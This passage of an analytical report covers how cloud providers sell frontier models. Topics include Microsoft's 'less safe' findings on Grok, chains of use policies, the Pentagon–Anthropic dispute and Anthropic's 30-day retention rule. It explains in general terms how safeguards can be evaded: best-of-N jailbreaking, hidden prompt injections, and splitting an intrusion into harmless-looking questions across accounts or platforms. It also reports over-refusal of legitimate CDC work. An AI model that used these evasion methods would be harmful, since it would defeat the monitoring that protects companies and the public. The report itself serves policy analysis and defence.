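| Grok 4.1 Fast | 17 November 2025, for Grok 4.1 | 27 February 2026 | "Less safe" | Advised to use both; cannot disable Microsoft's safety prompt |
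| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 8 April 2026 | "Less safe" | Required to use both |
| Grok 4.3 | No date found | By September 2026 | "Less safe" | Required to use both |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 | None in its August listing | No special requirement in that listing |

Microsoft's catalogue entry for *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* already used the words "less safe", although the launch announcement said only that the model "may demonstrate increased risks". By Grok 4.20, Microsoft was requiring the safeguards, but it opened a public preview of that model a day after the date on xAI's card. A bad test result had contributed to a delay of almost three months in 2025, whereas one in 2026 led to a paragraph in the catalogue and a condition on customers.

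This made the customer responsible for much of the risk. In the Grok 4.3 entry, Microsoft warns that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks" and tells customers to do their own evaluations. The warning is honest, and a careful hospital could act on it. But an engineer who chooses a model from the catalogue may never read that far, and the warning won't stop a customer who wants harmful output.

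Microsoft's own documentation was also inconsistent. Its *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* entry, last updated in May 2026, has a warning about Grok 4.1 that Microsoft seems to have copied from the earlier model's entry. The Grok 4.2 entry says that customers "should" use the safeguards that another entry for Grok 4.20 makes compulsory.

The warning then disappeared. In August 2026, Microsoft's *grok-4.6* entry had no safety finding or special conditions. It listed unsuitable uses, such as medical decisions without human oversight. Microsoft's launch post, reproduced in Argon Systems' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*, also mentions no safety finding and concentrates on benchmarks from the developer.

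xAI, which by then also called itself SpaceXAI, may simply have made a safer model. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) it reports that its standard set of jailbreaks succeeded 0.04% of the time, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5. On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, the rate went up, from 1.5% to 3.9%. Microsoft may also have been slower to finish its tests than to open the preview. It hasn't explained the change, and its low opinion of Grok 4.3 was still in the catalogue in September.

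### The same models at Amazon and Google

Google offered Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.1 Fast in preview by May 2026. In its list of partner models, Google praises each for an "industry-leading low hallucination rate" or for skill with tools, and gives no warning like Microsoft's. AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), dated 15 June, announced xAI's first model on Bedrock, more than a year after Grok 3 reached Azure. AWS recommended the model for uses including customer support and legal research, while Microsoft's entry for it includes the "less safe" finding.

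Amazon and Google may have tested the models privately, and either could have refused earlier versions of Grok for safety reasons, but they gave their customers no sign of it. A company choosing between clouds in the summer of 2026 would have found a prominent warning about Grok 4.3 on Azure and a friendly description of it on another cloud, and might reasonably have concluded that the problem was with Azure rather than the model.

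That creates an awkward incentive for Microsoft, since it pays for the tests, publishes an unflattering result and may lose the sale to a competitor that published nothing. AWS gives 18 August as the launch date for Grok 4.6. Microsoft followed on 26 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), this time without a warning. Two days later, AWS (2026) added the model to GovCloud. There is no evidence that competition made Microsoft drop the warning, but a cloud provider will find it hard to be strict when customers can get the same model from another provider.

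### Did Grok itself become safer?

xAI did change how it protected its models after the summer of 2025. Grok 4's safeguards had relied heavily on the system prompt. For Grok 4 Fast in September, xAI also trained the model on examples of correct refusals, and it did the same for Grok 4.1, as xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes. Training stays with a model wherever it runs, so this is a sensible change for a lab whose models run on other companies' servers. Microsoft's complaints could have prompted it. But other labs already trained their models to refuse, and xAI would have had good reason to copy them after Grok's embarrassments in July.

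xAI's own figures for Grok 4.20 are mixed. The model lied on 27% of MASK questions, down from 43% for Grok 4. On AgentHarm it complied with 30% of malicious tasks, up from 14%. Prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, succeeded 33% of the time on a test called AgentDojo, compared with 2% in Grok 4's card. xAI doesn't say whether it ran these tests under the same conditions for both models, and Grok 4 had been under explicit instructions to resist such attacks.

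Prompt injection is one of the risks that business customers should care about most, because a hijacked assistant could leak their files. If pressure from cloud customers had been making Grok safer, one would expect its resistance to prompt injection to have improved.

Another result matters to cloud customers because they write their own system prompts. In an automated audit, xAI gave its models system prompts that encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 complied 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI called the higher rate a side effect of making the model better at following system prompts, a feature that businesses want.

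xAI's documentation improved more clearly than its model did. The company has kept publishing model cards since August 2025, and their timing now matches its business releases. The Grok 4.20 card is dated the day before Azure's preview, when consumers already had the model. The Grok 4.6 card came out six days before the Bedrock launch, while the model was still unavailable in the consumer apps. The clouds may have encouraged this, since Microsoft's catalogue entries refer customers to xAI's cards for details. California's frontier AI law is a strong rival explanation, because it also calls for published information about new models, and xAI (2025) states that its framework complies with the law.

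Business customers may also be changing what the cards are for. SpaceXAI writes that the "primary purpose" of the Grok 4.6 card is to describe the model's capabilities and where it is most useful. About twenty pages of results on coding, office work, engineering and similar tasks come before the first page on cyberattacks. The card also includes results on biology, jailbreaks and refusals, and SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of the model to check its cyber results. The card is fuller than the seven pages SpaceXAI published about Grok 4, but it is also partly marketing.

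### Open-weight models

A cloud provider can list an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, without the developer's help. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Microsoft put it on Azure nine days later, after Nadella had hurried his engineers to test and deploy it, and Amazon offered it the day after that. DeepSeek's technical report described R1's training and its results in mathematics and programming. It gave no results from tests of whether R1 could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

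Microsoft said that it had red teamed R1 and reviewed its security. It may have counted DeepSeek's missing tests against the model, but it listed R1 anyway. Cisco, a networking company, reported that same week that it had tried fifty harmful prompts from a public test on R1 and that the model had blocked none of them. Open weights let a cloud provider retrain a model, which it can seldom do with a lab's private one. In April 2025 Microsoft published a version of R1 that it had trained further, partly to reduce harmful answers.

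If Microsoft and Amazon had refused to offer R1, they would have stopped few determined people from using it, since anyone could download it. But they would have withheld their servers, support and reputation from a developer that had published almost nothing about severe risks. Neither company thought this was worth doing. A lab deciding whether to pay for expensive biology tests could have concluded that the clouds would sell its model without them.

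### Do developers that sell to businesses disclose more?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it discloses about how it built a model, the model itself and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the researchers had changed some of the indicators. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

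IBM sells almost entirely to businesses, and so do Writer and AI21 Labs, two smaller developers that also did well. This somewhat supports the idea that business customers reward openness. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both sold to businesses through clouds for years, finished in the middle, and xAI came last though it had been on Azure for more than six months. Owning a cloud didn't guarantee openness either. In the first edition in 2023, Amazon's Titan Text scored 12, the lowest of the ten models.

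IBM may find disclosure easier because its models are well behind the frontier and it has fewer secrets to protect. Many of the indicators also cover matters such as training data sources, which a company's lawyers want to know about because of copyright. A developer could earn most of the points without testing whether its model helps people make weapons.

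## Whose use policy binds a cloud customer?

Microsoft required customers to use its content filter with some Grok models, but filters catch only some kinds of misuse. For the rest, clouds and labs rely on use policies. A company that buys a model through a cloud may have to follow the cloud's policy, the lab's, or both, often depending on which of them is legally the seller.

### How the rules pass down

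Suppose a software company adds a writing assistant to its product, using a model it rents through a cloud, and a bank buys the product for its staff. The lab has a contract with the cloud, the cloud has one with the software company, and the software company has one with the bank. A contract generally binds only the companies that sign it. If the lab bans covert surveillance, the ban binds the bank only if it appears in terms the bank accepts.

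Microsoft applies its Acceptable Use Policy to the customer and to anyone who uses the service through that customer. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) lists the terms that a software firm then has to pass on to its own customers. Microsoft's code of conduct applies where Optro uses OpenAI's models through Azure, but OpenAI's own usage policy applies to a testing feature that uses OpenAI directly. Optro refers customers to Anthropic's policy for Claude and to AWS's policy for AWS's AI services. Two features of one product could therefore run on the same OpenAI model under different rules, and few users would know.

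Information doesn't travel up the chain as easily. If a bank employee used the assistant to write fraudulent letters, the software company would be in the best position to notice, and the lab might never hear about it. Microsoft recommends that its customers find a way to identify and block people who misuse their applications, and that they let those people appeal.

### Three clouds compared

Microsoft writes the rules for OpenAI's models on Azure. In the April 2025 version of its code of conduct, Microsoft lists eight things customers must do, such as testing their applications continuously and telling people when they are dealing with an AI. It also lists 21 restrictions, including a ban on American state and local police using the services for facial recognition and a ban on anyone using them to build an erotic chatbot. The code has no clause about armed forces, but customers may not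 use the services in any way that can "inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Taken literally, that would rule out much of what armies do. Microsoft can cut off customers at its sole discretion if it decides they have broken the code.

The seller on Bedrock varies by model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude there, and customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms as well as AWS's. They must follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer its reasonable questions about who they are and what they are doing. Anthropic may suspend them if it reasonably believes that they or their users have broken the policy, and they must defend Anthropic if someone sues it over a breach. For Alibaba's Qwen models, AWS is the seller, and the additional terms are the licences published with the weights.

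AWS also has its own Responsible AI Policy, which covers other companies' models and bans intentional disinformation and unlawful tracking, among other things. An earlier version of Anthropic's Bedrock terms required customers to comply with AWS's policies as well as Anthropic's.

Anthropic would find it hard to use its right of suspension without AWS's help, because AWS runs the model and Anthropic doesn't normally see the prompts. AWS tells customers in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that its automated systems may check for breaches of the model developer's policies as well as AWS's own. AWS generally doesn't let its staff read customers' traffic, except for certain models and for child abuse material, so in most cases software has to detect any breach.

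Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Google hosts and manages Vertex AI and Anthropic isn't responsible for it, much as with Bedrock. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated classifiers that look for violations of two of Google's own policies. If they flag something suspicious, Google may store the prompts for up to 30 days, though customers can ask to opt out of storage. Google employees may read the prompts and ask the customer to explain, and Google may suspend a customer for severe or repeated abuse. Google is less clear than AWS about whether anyone looks for breaches of a partner's rules.

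| | OpenAI's models on Azure | Claude on Bedrock | Claude run by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Microsoft | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic and Google |
| Who can see a breach | Microsoft | AWS, mostly through automated checks | Google |
| Who can cut the customer off | Microsoft | AWS or Anthropic | Google, and probably Anthropic |

### OpenAI stops reviewing apps before launch

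OpenAI had use rules and people to enforce them before any cloud sold its models. When it opened its API in 2020, developers had to pass a review before launching an application to the public. OpenAI asked how risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. Azure OpenAI Service came a year later, so OpenAI can't have learned to review applications by selling through Azure.

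OpenAI ended the review on 1 March 2023, the same day it changed its data terms. Until then, developers had to submit a form describing their idea and wait for approval. Afterwards they could launch straight away, and OpenAI would look for problem apps by monitoring their traffic. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI had approved "the overwhelming majority" of apps under the review, and that its monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year.

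Those are reasonable arguments. A fraudster can lie about their plans on a form, whereas traffic shows what an app does. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that a review is useless, since developers who expected a refusal may not have applied. Monitoring also finds a harmful app only after people have started using it, and only if somebody can see the traffic. OpenAI had less data to check when customers had arranged for it to store none, and Microsoft was responsible for monitoring on Azure.

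The change let OpenAI take on many more developers when it needed revenue, but there is no sign that Microsoft asked for it. Microsoft itself still restricted its service to approved companies and partners, which had to register first, according to an older version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*. For a time, then, a developer with a dubious idea would have found it easier to start with OpenAI than with Azure.

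Contract terms have become longer. The older Azure code asked customers for measures such as human oversight "as appropriate for the application and circumstances". Microsoft later merged this and other codes into one for all its AI services, and in April 2025 it added a section on systems that act with little or no human intervention. Customers must be able to monitor such a system and intervene, especially before it does something irreversible.

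This covers some of the same ground as OpenAI's old review, but now the customer judges its own application. A careful bank may well do this better than an OpenAI reviewer with a form and a long queue, but a careless start-up can accept the terms without reading them, and Microsoft may find out only when something goes wrong. Longer terms give Microsoft more grounds for cutting off a customer it catches breaking them, but do little to stop someone who intends to make a weapon and has no reason to follow them.

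### The Pentagon tries OpenAI's models through Azure

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned uses of its models that carried a high risk of physical harm, such as "weapons development" and "military and warfare" (quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*). But Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, according to The Intercept (2024).

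WIRED later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023 (summarized in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*). A Microsoft spokesperson told WIRED that the service became available to the US government in 2023 and was subject to Microsoft's terms. The spokesperson didn't say when the Pentagon got access, but said the service wasn't approved for top-secret work until 2025.

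In October 2023, while OpenAI's ban was still in force, a Microsoft employee presented at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles. One slide suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, the software that helps commanders direct troops and artillery. Microsoft said it had pitched this idea but hadn't started doing it, although the slide listed it among "common" uses. According to The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024), OpenAI said it had played no part in the pitch, had sold nothing to the Defense Department, and prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or injure people. Microsoft told The Intercept that if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract, Microsoft's usage policies would apply.

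Both companies could be right. OpenAI's ban applied to OpenAI's customers, and the Pentagon was Microsoft's customer. OpenAI could have required Microsoft to impose the ban on its own customers, but their licence is not public, and Microsoft's answer suggests that it contained no such condition. OpenAI was very likely not surprised, since Microsoft was already a major defence contractor. Anyone who read OpenAI's policy in 2023 would have wrongly thought that the American military couldn't use its models.

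OpenAI then removed the words "military and warfare" in a general rewrite that it said would make the policy clearer. It kept the ban on developing or using weapons. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, said OpenAI wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers about such risks, thought the new wording emphasized legality more than safety.

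OpenAI's ban didn't restrict Microsoft's sales through Azure, so OpenAI had no need to lift it for Microsoft's sake. The ban did restrict OpenAI's own government business, which is closer to the reason Felix gave. Microsoft's sales came about seven months before OpenAI dropped the ban, and they may have made it look pointless or shown OpenAI that there was money in defence, but nobody at OpenAI has said so.

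Azure remained important after the ban ended. In August 2024, Microsoft and Palantir agreed to offer AI services to defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments, in a partnership centred on GPT-4, according to Fortune (2024). That year the US military's Africa Command described Azure, with its OpenAI tools, as the only cloud that could meet its needs.

### Anthropic refuses "all lawful purposes"

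Anthropic also reached the military through other companies. It made Claude available on a Palantir platform in late 2024, and by public accounts it was the first large language model to run inside classified systems (Scientific American). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on partners' platforms. But Anthropic required those partners to accept a usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the government, describes the policy. By January 2026 the policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

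The Pentagon worked under these terms until autumn 2025. It then wanted to use Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. He also said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work, as quoted by Notebookcheck.

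Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that Google and xAI had agreed to the clause and also removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI agreed too, but supplied the same ChatGPT that the public uses, which could still refuse some requests.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to select and kill people without human control, and that surveillance law wasn't written with AI in mind. The Pentagon disliked letting a supplier set such limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later complained that officials would have had to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans.

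On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also wrote that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so Hegseth was in effect telling them to choose between the Pentagon and Claude. Anthropic responded that the law let him restrict only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. On 5 March, Microsoft became the first major company to say it would keep offering Anthropic's products. Amazon and Google also kept selling Claude, and in October Google's customers got access to the version of Claude that Anthropic runs.

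The clouds had invested in Anthropic and had customers who depended on Claude, so they had reason not to obey Hegseth even if they disagreed with Anthropic about autonomous weapons. Still, if they had obeyed him, Anthropic would have lost much of its access to large businesses over two clauses in a military contract, and other labs would have noticed. A lab that sells through three clouds is also exposed to pressure on any of them.

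### OpenAI's terms for classified work

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on classified systems within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. On 2 March the two sides added that the models would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys, and that agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

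These limits mostly restate existing rules. A source told Axios that they reflect current law and Pentagon policy and weren't meant to create new standards (*OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*). OpenAI and Anthropic differed mainly over whether to rely on existing law, which Anthropic thought had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government may legally collect. OpenAI argues that its contract locks in the relevant laws and policies as they stood in early 2026, so later changes can't loosen the limits. But the published wording gives a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons.

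OpenAI also limits the technology by supplying its models only through the cloud, running its own safety software alongside them and involving engineers and researchers with security clearances. It contrasts this with labs that, in its view, relied mainly on usage policies. It says that supplying models only in data centres rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model running on the device itself. But a model in a data centre could still help choose targets for a weapon somewhere else. Khlaaf made a similar point in 2024, saying that software used for military planning affects where weapons are deployed.

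The Pentagon also wanted models that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* cites a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then retracted that. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The corresponding section of the classified agreement is entirely redacted, so outsiders can't see the final wording.

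### What a lab can see on someone else's network

When a business uses Claude through Anthropic's own API, Anthropic's software can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On the Pentagon's systems it worked quite differently, according to the California court's findings:

1. Anthropic supplied a finished model to the Pentagon or to its main contractor.
2. The cloud provider and the Pentagon tested its security and its answers, without Anthropic's supervision, and decided whether to approve it.
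3. The model then ran where Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.
4. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the tool couldn't block anything.
5. If Anthropic wanted to change the model's behaviour, it had to train a replacement and send that through testing.

The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had good reason to stress its lack of control in the lawsuit, since the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military operations. But the government produced no evidence of hidden access and backed away from the claim.

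Anthropic couldn't see the traffic, so it could learn of a breach only if somebody told it. About the only check it had was to ask a contractor. One of its executives asked a software company that worked for the Pentagon about the use of Claude in a military operation. It isn't clear whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's reliability, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael nevertheless cited the question as evidence that Anthropic was a security risk.

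The refusals that a lab trains into a model still work on a network the lab can't see. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The refusals had stopped legitimate users without anyone at Anthropic needing to read their prompts. A use policy, by contrast, would have depended on the CDC's scientists following it.

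OpenAI's arrangement is meant to let it check for itself how the military uses its models. If its safety software and cleared staff work as described, it sees much more of the classified use than Anthropic did. It also has fewer grounds to object, because it has allowed every lawful purpose. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but a lab would probably hesitate to do that to a customer that had just tried to cut a competitor off from its business partners. For unclassified work, the Pentagon now has ChatGPT Mil, which keeps data inside the department's environment, according to Fortune (2026).

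Commercial customers can also limit what a lab can see, though with less secrecy. If a bank uses Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic's terms allow the company to ask what the bank is doing, but Anthropic first needs a reason to ask.

### The courts divide

Two courts considered the government's action under different laws and disagreed about whether to suspend it. After those rulings, in April 2026, Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

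On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that Hegseth had no authority to order a wider boycott, the part that threatened the cloud providers. The judge noted that the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the disputed restrictions were in place. The clearance had required extensive compliance work, but it didn't protect Anthropic when the company refused to change its terms. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

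A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in the case about the other designation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" so that the model wouldn't do work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That fear is mostly about what a lab does before it hands over a model. If other judges accept the argument, the government could treat training a model to refuse certain military tasks as a security risk.

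On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but cloud providers can sell it to everyone else.

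### When the lab's rules survive

Selling through Bedrock strengthened Anthropic's rules. Anthropic remained the seller, AWS added its own prohibitions, and AWS's software may look for breaches that Anthropic couldn't see. On Azure in 2023, Microsoft sold OpenAI's models under its own terms, which replaced OpenAI's rules. Some of those terms were probably stricter than OpenAI's, but on military use they allowed a customer that OpenAI's public policy excluded.

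Labs have some say in whose use policy binds a cloud customer. OpenAI had one large cloud partner, which was also its main investor, and may have had little room to insist on its own policy. Anthropic had at least two clouds to sell through and could bargain harder. By June 2026 it could require that its policies for Covered Models apply on every platform, including those that cloud companies run.

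The military dispute was different, because Anthropic's rules had already reached the customer through its partners. The Pentagon had knowingly worked under them for months before it decided not to accept such rules from any supplier. The decision didn't depend on a cloud provider weakening Anthropic's policy, and no provider could have enforced that policy against the Pentagon.

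## What happened when zero data retention met misuse monitoring

On the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic couldn't see how people used Claude. Many businesses had similar arrangements because they didn't want a lab to see what they typed. In June 2026 Anthropic decided this was too risky for its most capable models and announced that every platform selling them must keep customers' prompts for 30 days. The rule broke a promise that had helped sell those models to banks and hospitals.

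### What customers had been promised

Amazon Bedrock kept prompts and outputs inside AWS's systems, and the model's developer never saw them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that this was true of every model on the service before Fable 5, and that the guarantee got Bedrock through customers' procurement, legal reviews and security questionnaires.

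Azure was less private by default, because Microsoft's employees could read stored prompts that its systems flagged. Customers could apply for an exemption from storage, which left those employees nothing to review. Law firms handling privileged documents had good reason to apply, but fraudsters could also use the exemption to avoid review, which is presumably why Microsoft wanted to approve each customer.

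Anthropic's direct customers could also get zero data retention (ZDR), but Anthropic still kept the results from its safety classifiers, which label traffic as harmful or harmless, to enforce its usage policy. Even after discarding the text, it could therefore know that a customer had sent something suspicious.

All these arrangements allowed software to check each request as it arrived and then discard it, but they made it very hard to compare today's request with one from last week.

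### A harmful project in harmless pieces

Someone who wants to break into a company's network might first ask a model to explain a known weakness in a program the company uses. A few days later, from another account, they might ask how remote-access tools work, and later still what activity security software can detect. System administrators ask questions like these every day, so the questions look suspicious only to someone who sees them together and can connect them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters much the same example.

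Software that checks one request at a time must either refuse all such questions, which would annoy many administrators, or answer them all, which would occasionally help a criminal. A record of related requests could benefit honest customers by letting the software refuse fewer innocent questions, though few of those customers had asked for it.

Anthropic's examples include spying by governments, data extortion and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets through. To use invented numbers, suppose a filter has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 300 variations then has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of getting at least one past the filter. A filter that works well on single requests can therefore still fail against a persistent attacker.

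Best-of-N is a weaker argument for storing prompts than it seems. A classifier would probably flag most of an attacker's 299 failed attempts, and Anthropic was already keeping classifier results for ZDR customers, so in principle it could count the flags without keeping any text. The network break-in is a better argument for storage, because perhaps none of the questions involved would be flagged.

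AWS keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock. For most OpenAI models there, it keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. Under the OpenAI rule, someone could plan a break-in through innocent-looking questions and leave no record.

### Anthropic's rule of 9 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and made them the first Covered Models. From that day, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days "on every platform where these models are offered". Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Any business can buy Fable, while Anthropic gives Mythos only to approved partners. Anthropic designated the 5.1 versions as Covered Models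 on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November, according to its *Covered Models*.

The rule made no difference to people using Claude's consumer apps, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected businesses with zero data retention, and only when they used the new models. A business buying directly from Anthropic could turn on storage for one workspace and leave the others as they were. On Azure, a business had to create a separate subscription.

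Anthropic protected the stored data with controls that a bank's auditor would recognize. By default, its employees can't read conversations. If an automated system flags one, a member of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that reviewers can't alter records the access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it longer. Under its general policy, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

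These are ordinary compliance methods, used here to support a frontier AI safeguard. A lab that had never dealt with auditors might have collected the same data and let far more people read it. But the policy isn't evidence of where Anthropic learned these methods, since most competent security managers would have suggested them.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that Anthropic has argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but has not shown that the period must be 30 days. A patient attacker could get around that limit by waiting 31 days between steps. OpenAI, Azure and Anthropic had all used the same limit in 2023, so Anthropic had in effect removed an exemption from a common practice for its best models.

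### Four settings and a refused request

AWS gives Bedrock customers a setting that determines what may happen to their data. AWS's *Data retention* lists four modes, which the table orders from least to most permissive.

| Mode | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores nothing and shares nothing |
| `default` | AWS follows the model's usual policy and may store data for safety, but doesn't give it to the developer |
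| `aws_review` | AWS may also let its own staff read stored prompts and outputs |
| `provider_data_share` | AWS may share the data with the model's developer, although it says it no longer does so |

Customers can choose a mode for a whole account or for one project within it. A project or account can also be set to `inherit`, which means it sets no mode of its own. Bedrock checks the project first, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first value that isn't `inherit`.

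Each model has a list of supported modes. A permissive mode doesn't make AWS store all of an account's traffic. For example, an account set to `aws_review` can still use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, without AWS storing any of that traffic.

Suppose a bank has set its account to `none` and left its projects on `inherit`. One of its engineers switches a coding assistant from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5:

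1. The assistant sends a prompt to Bedrock.
2. Bedrock finds `inherit` on the project, so it takes `none` from the account.
3. It compares `none` with Fable 5's list, which contains only `aws_review` and `provider_data_share`.
4. It refuses the request and returns an error. Fable 5 never receives the prompt.

The engineer may well think something is broken. In *How to Fix Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Error on Amazon Bedrock*, an article for AWS, Fuentes describes the same refusal for an account set to `default` and reassures developers that their code isn't at fault.

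An engineer with the right permissions could clear the error with one command that sets the project to `aws_review`. The account's `none` setting wouldn't prevent this, because Bedrock checks the project's setting first. The bank also needs an organization-wide policy that stops anyone from choosing another mode. AWS supplies one, along with a milder version that allows storage but no human review. The engineer would then have to ask for an exception, and the bank's lawyers could allow Fable 5 in one project while keeping everything else on `none`.

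The setting covers only one AWS region, a group of data centres in one area, so a bank that uses several regions has to set it in each. If the bank lets AWS send requests to other regions when servers are busy, AWS stores the prompts wherever it processes them.

### First the data left AWS, then it stayed

When Fable 5 launched in June, its list contained only `provider_data_share`. At the time, AWS's *Data retention* said AWS would share customers' prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. AWS also announced that Anthropic required human review. AWS warned that customers' data would leave its "data and security boundary".

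Anthropic described the arrangement differently, telling Bedrock customers in the early version of its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that "retained data stays in AWS". Chris Farris, the Securosis analyst who had called AWS a mere passthrough, thought both statements could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data on AWS's servers. But neither company had confirmed that in writing, as a privacy officer would need in order to record where personal data goes.

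AWS's guide was also confusing about older models. In it, AWS promised that nothing would change for them, but used Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data it keeps. In the later guide, AWS uses Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data it doesn't keep.

Customers had these terms for three days before Anthropic temporarily withdrew both models under a US export-control directive. The terms had changed by the time Fable 5.1 reached Bedrock. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* dates the launch to 1 September and reports that the new model required `aws_review`. AWS told customers that Amazon staff would carry out the human review inside AWS's boundary.

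AWS also applied the new mode to Fable 5. On 2 September ConductAtlas, which records changes to companies' terms, noted that AWS had removed a reference to the data contract governing transfers to Anthropic, which is consistent with the transfers having ended. The switch therefore came between mid-June and 1 September, though AWS's guide gives no exact date.

AWS could again tell customers that no developer sees their prompts. Anthropic kept its 30 days of storage and its human review, but Amazon's employees now did the reviewing. This was also a concession by AWS, which had advertised Bedrock as a service whose operators have no access to customers' data. According to AWS's guide, some developers require Amazon to conduct human review "as a condition of access to their models". This is rare published evidence of either company requiring a control of the other, and in this case the lab required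 it of the cloud provider.

The new arrangement may also catch less misuse. Someone planning the network break-in could ask one question on Bedrock and the next on Anthropic's own platform, leaving each company with half the evidence. The companies would have to compare records to see the whole plan, and AWS's guide doesn't describe a way to do that.

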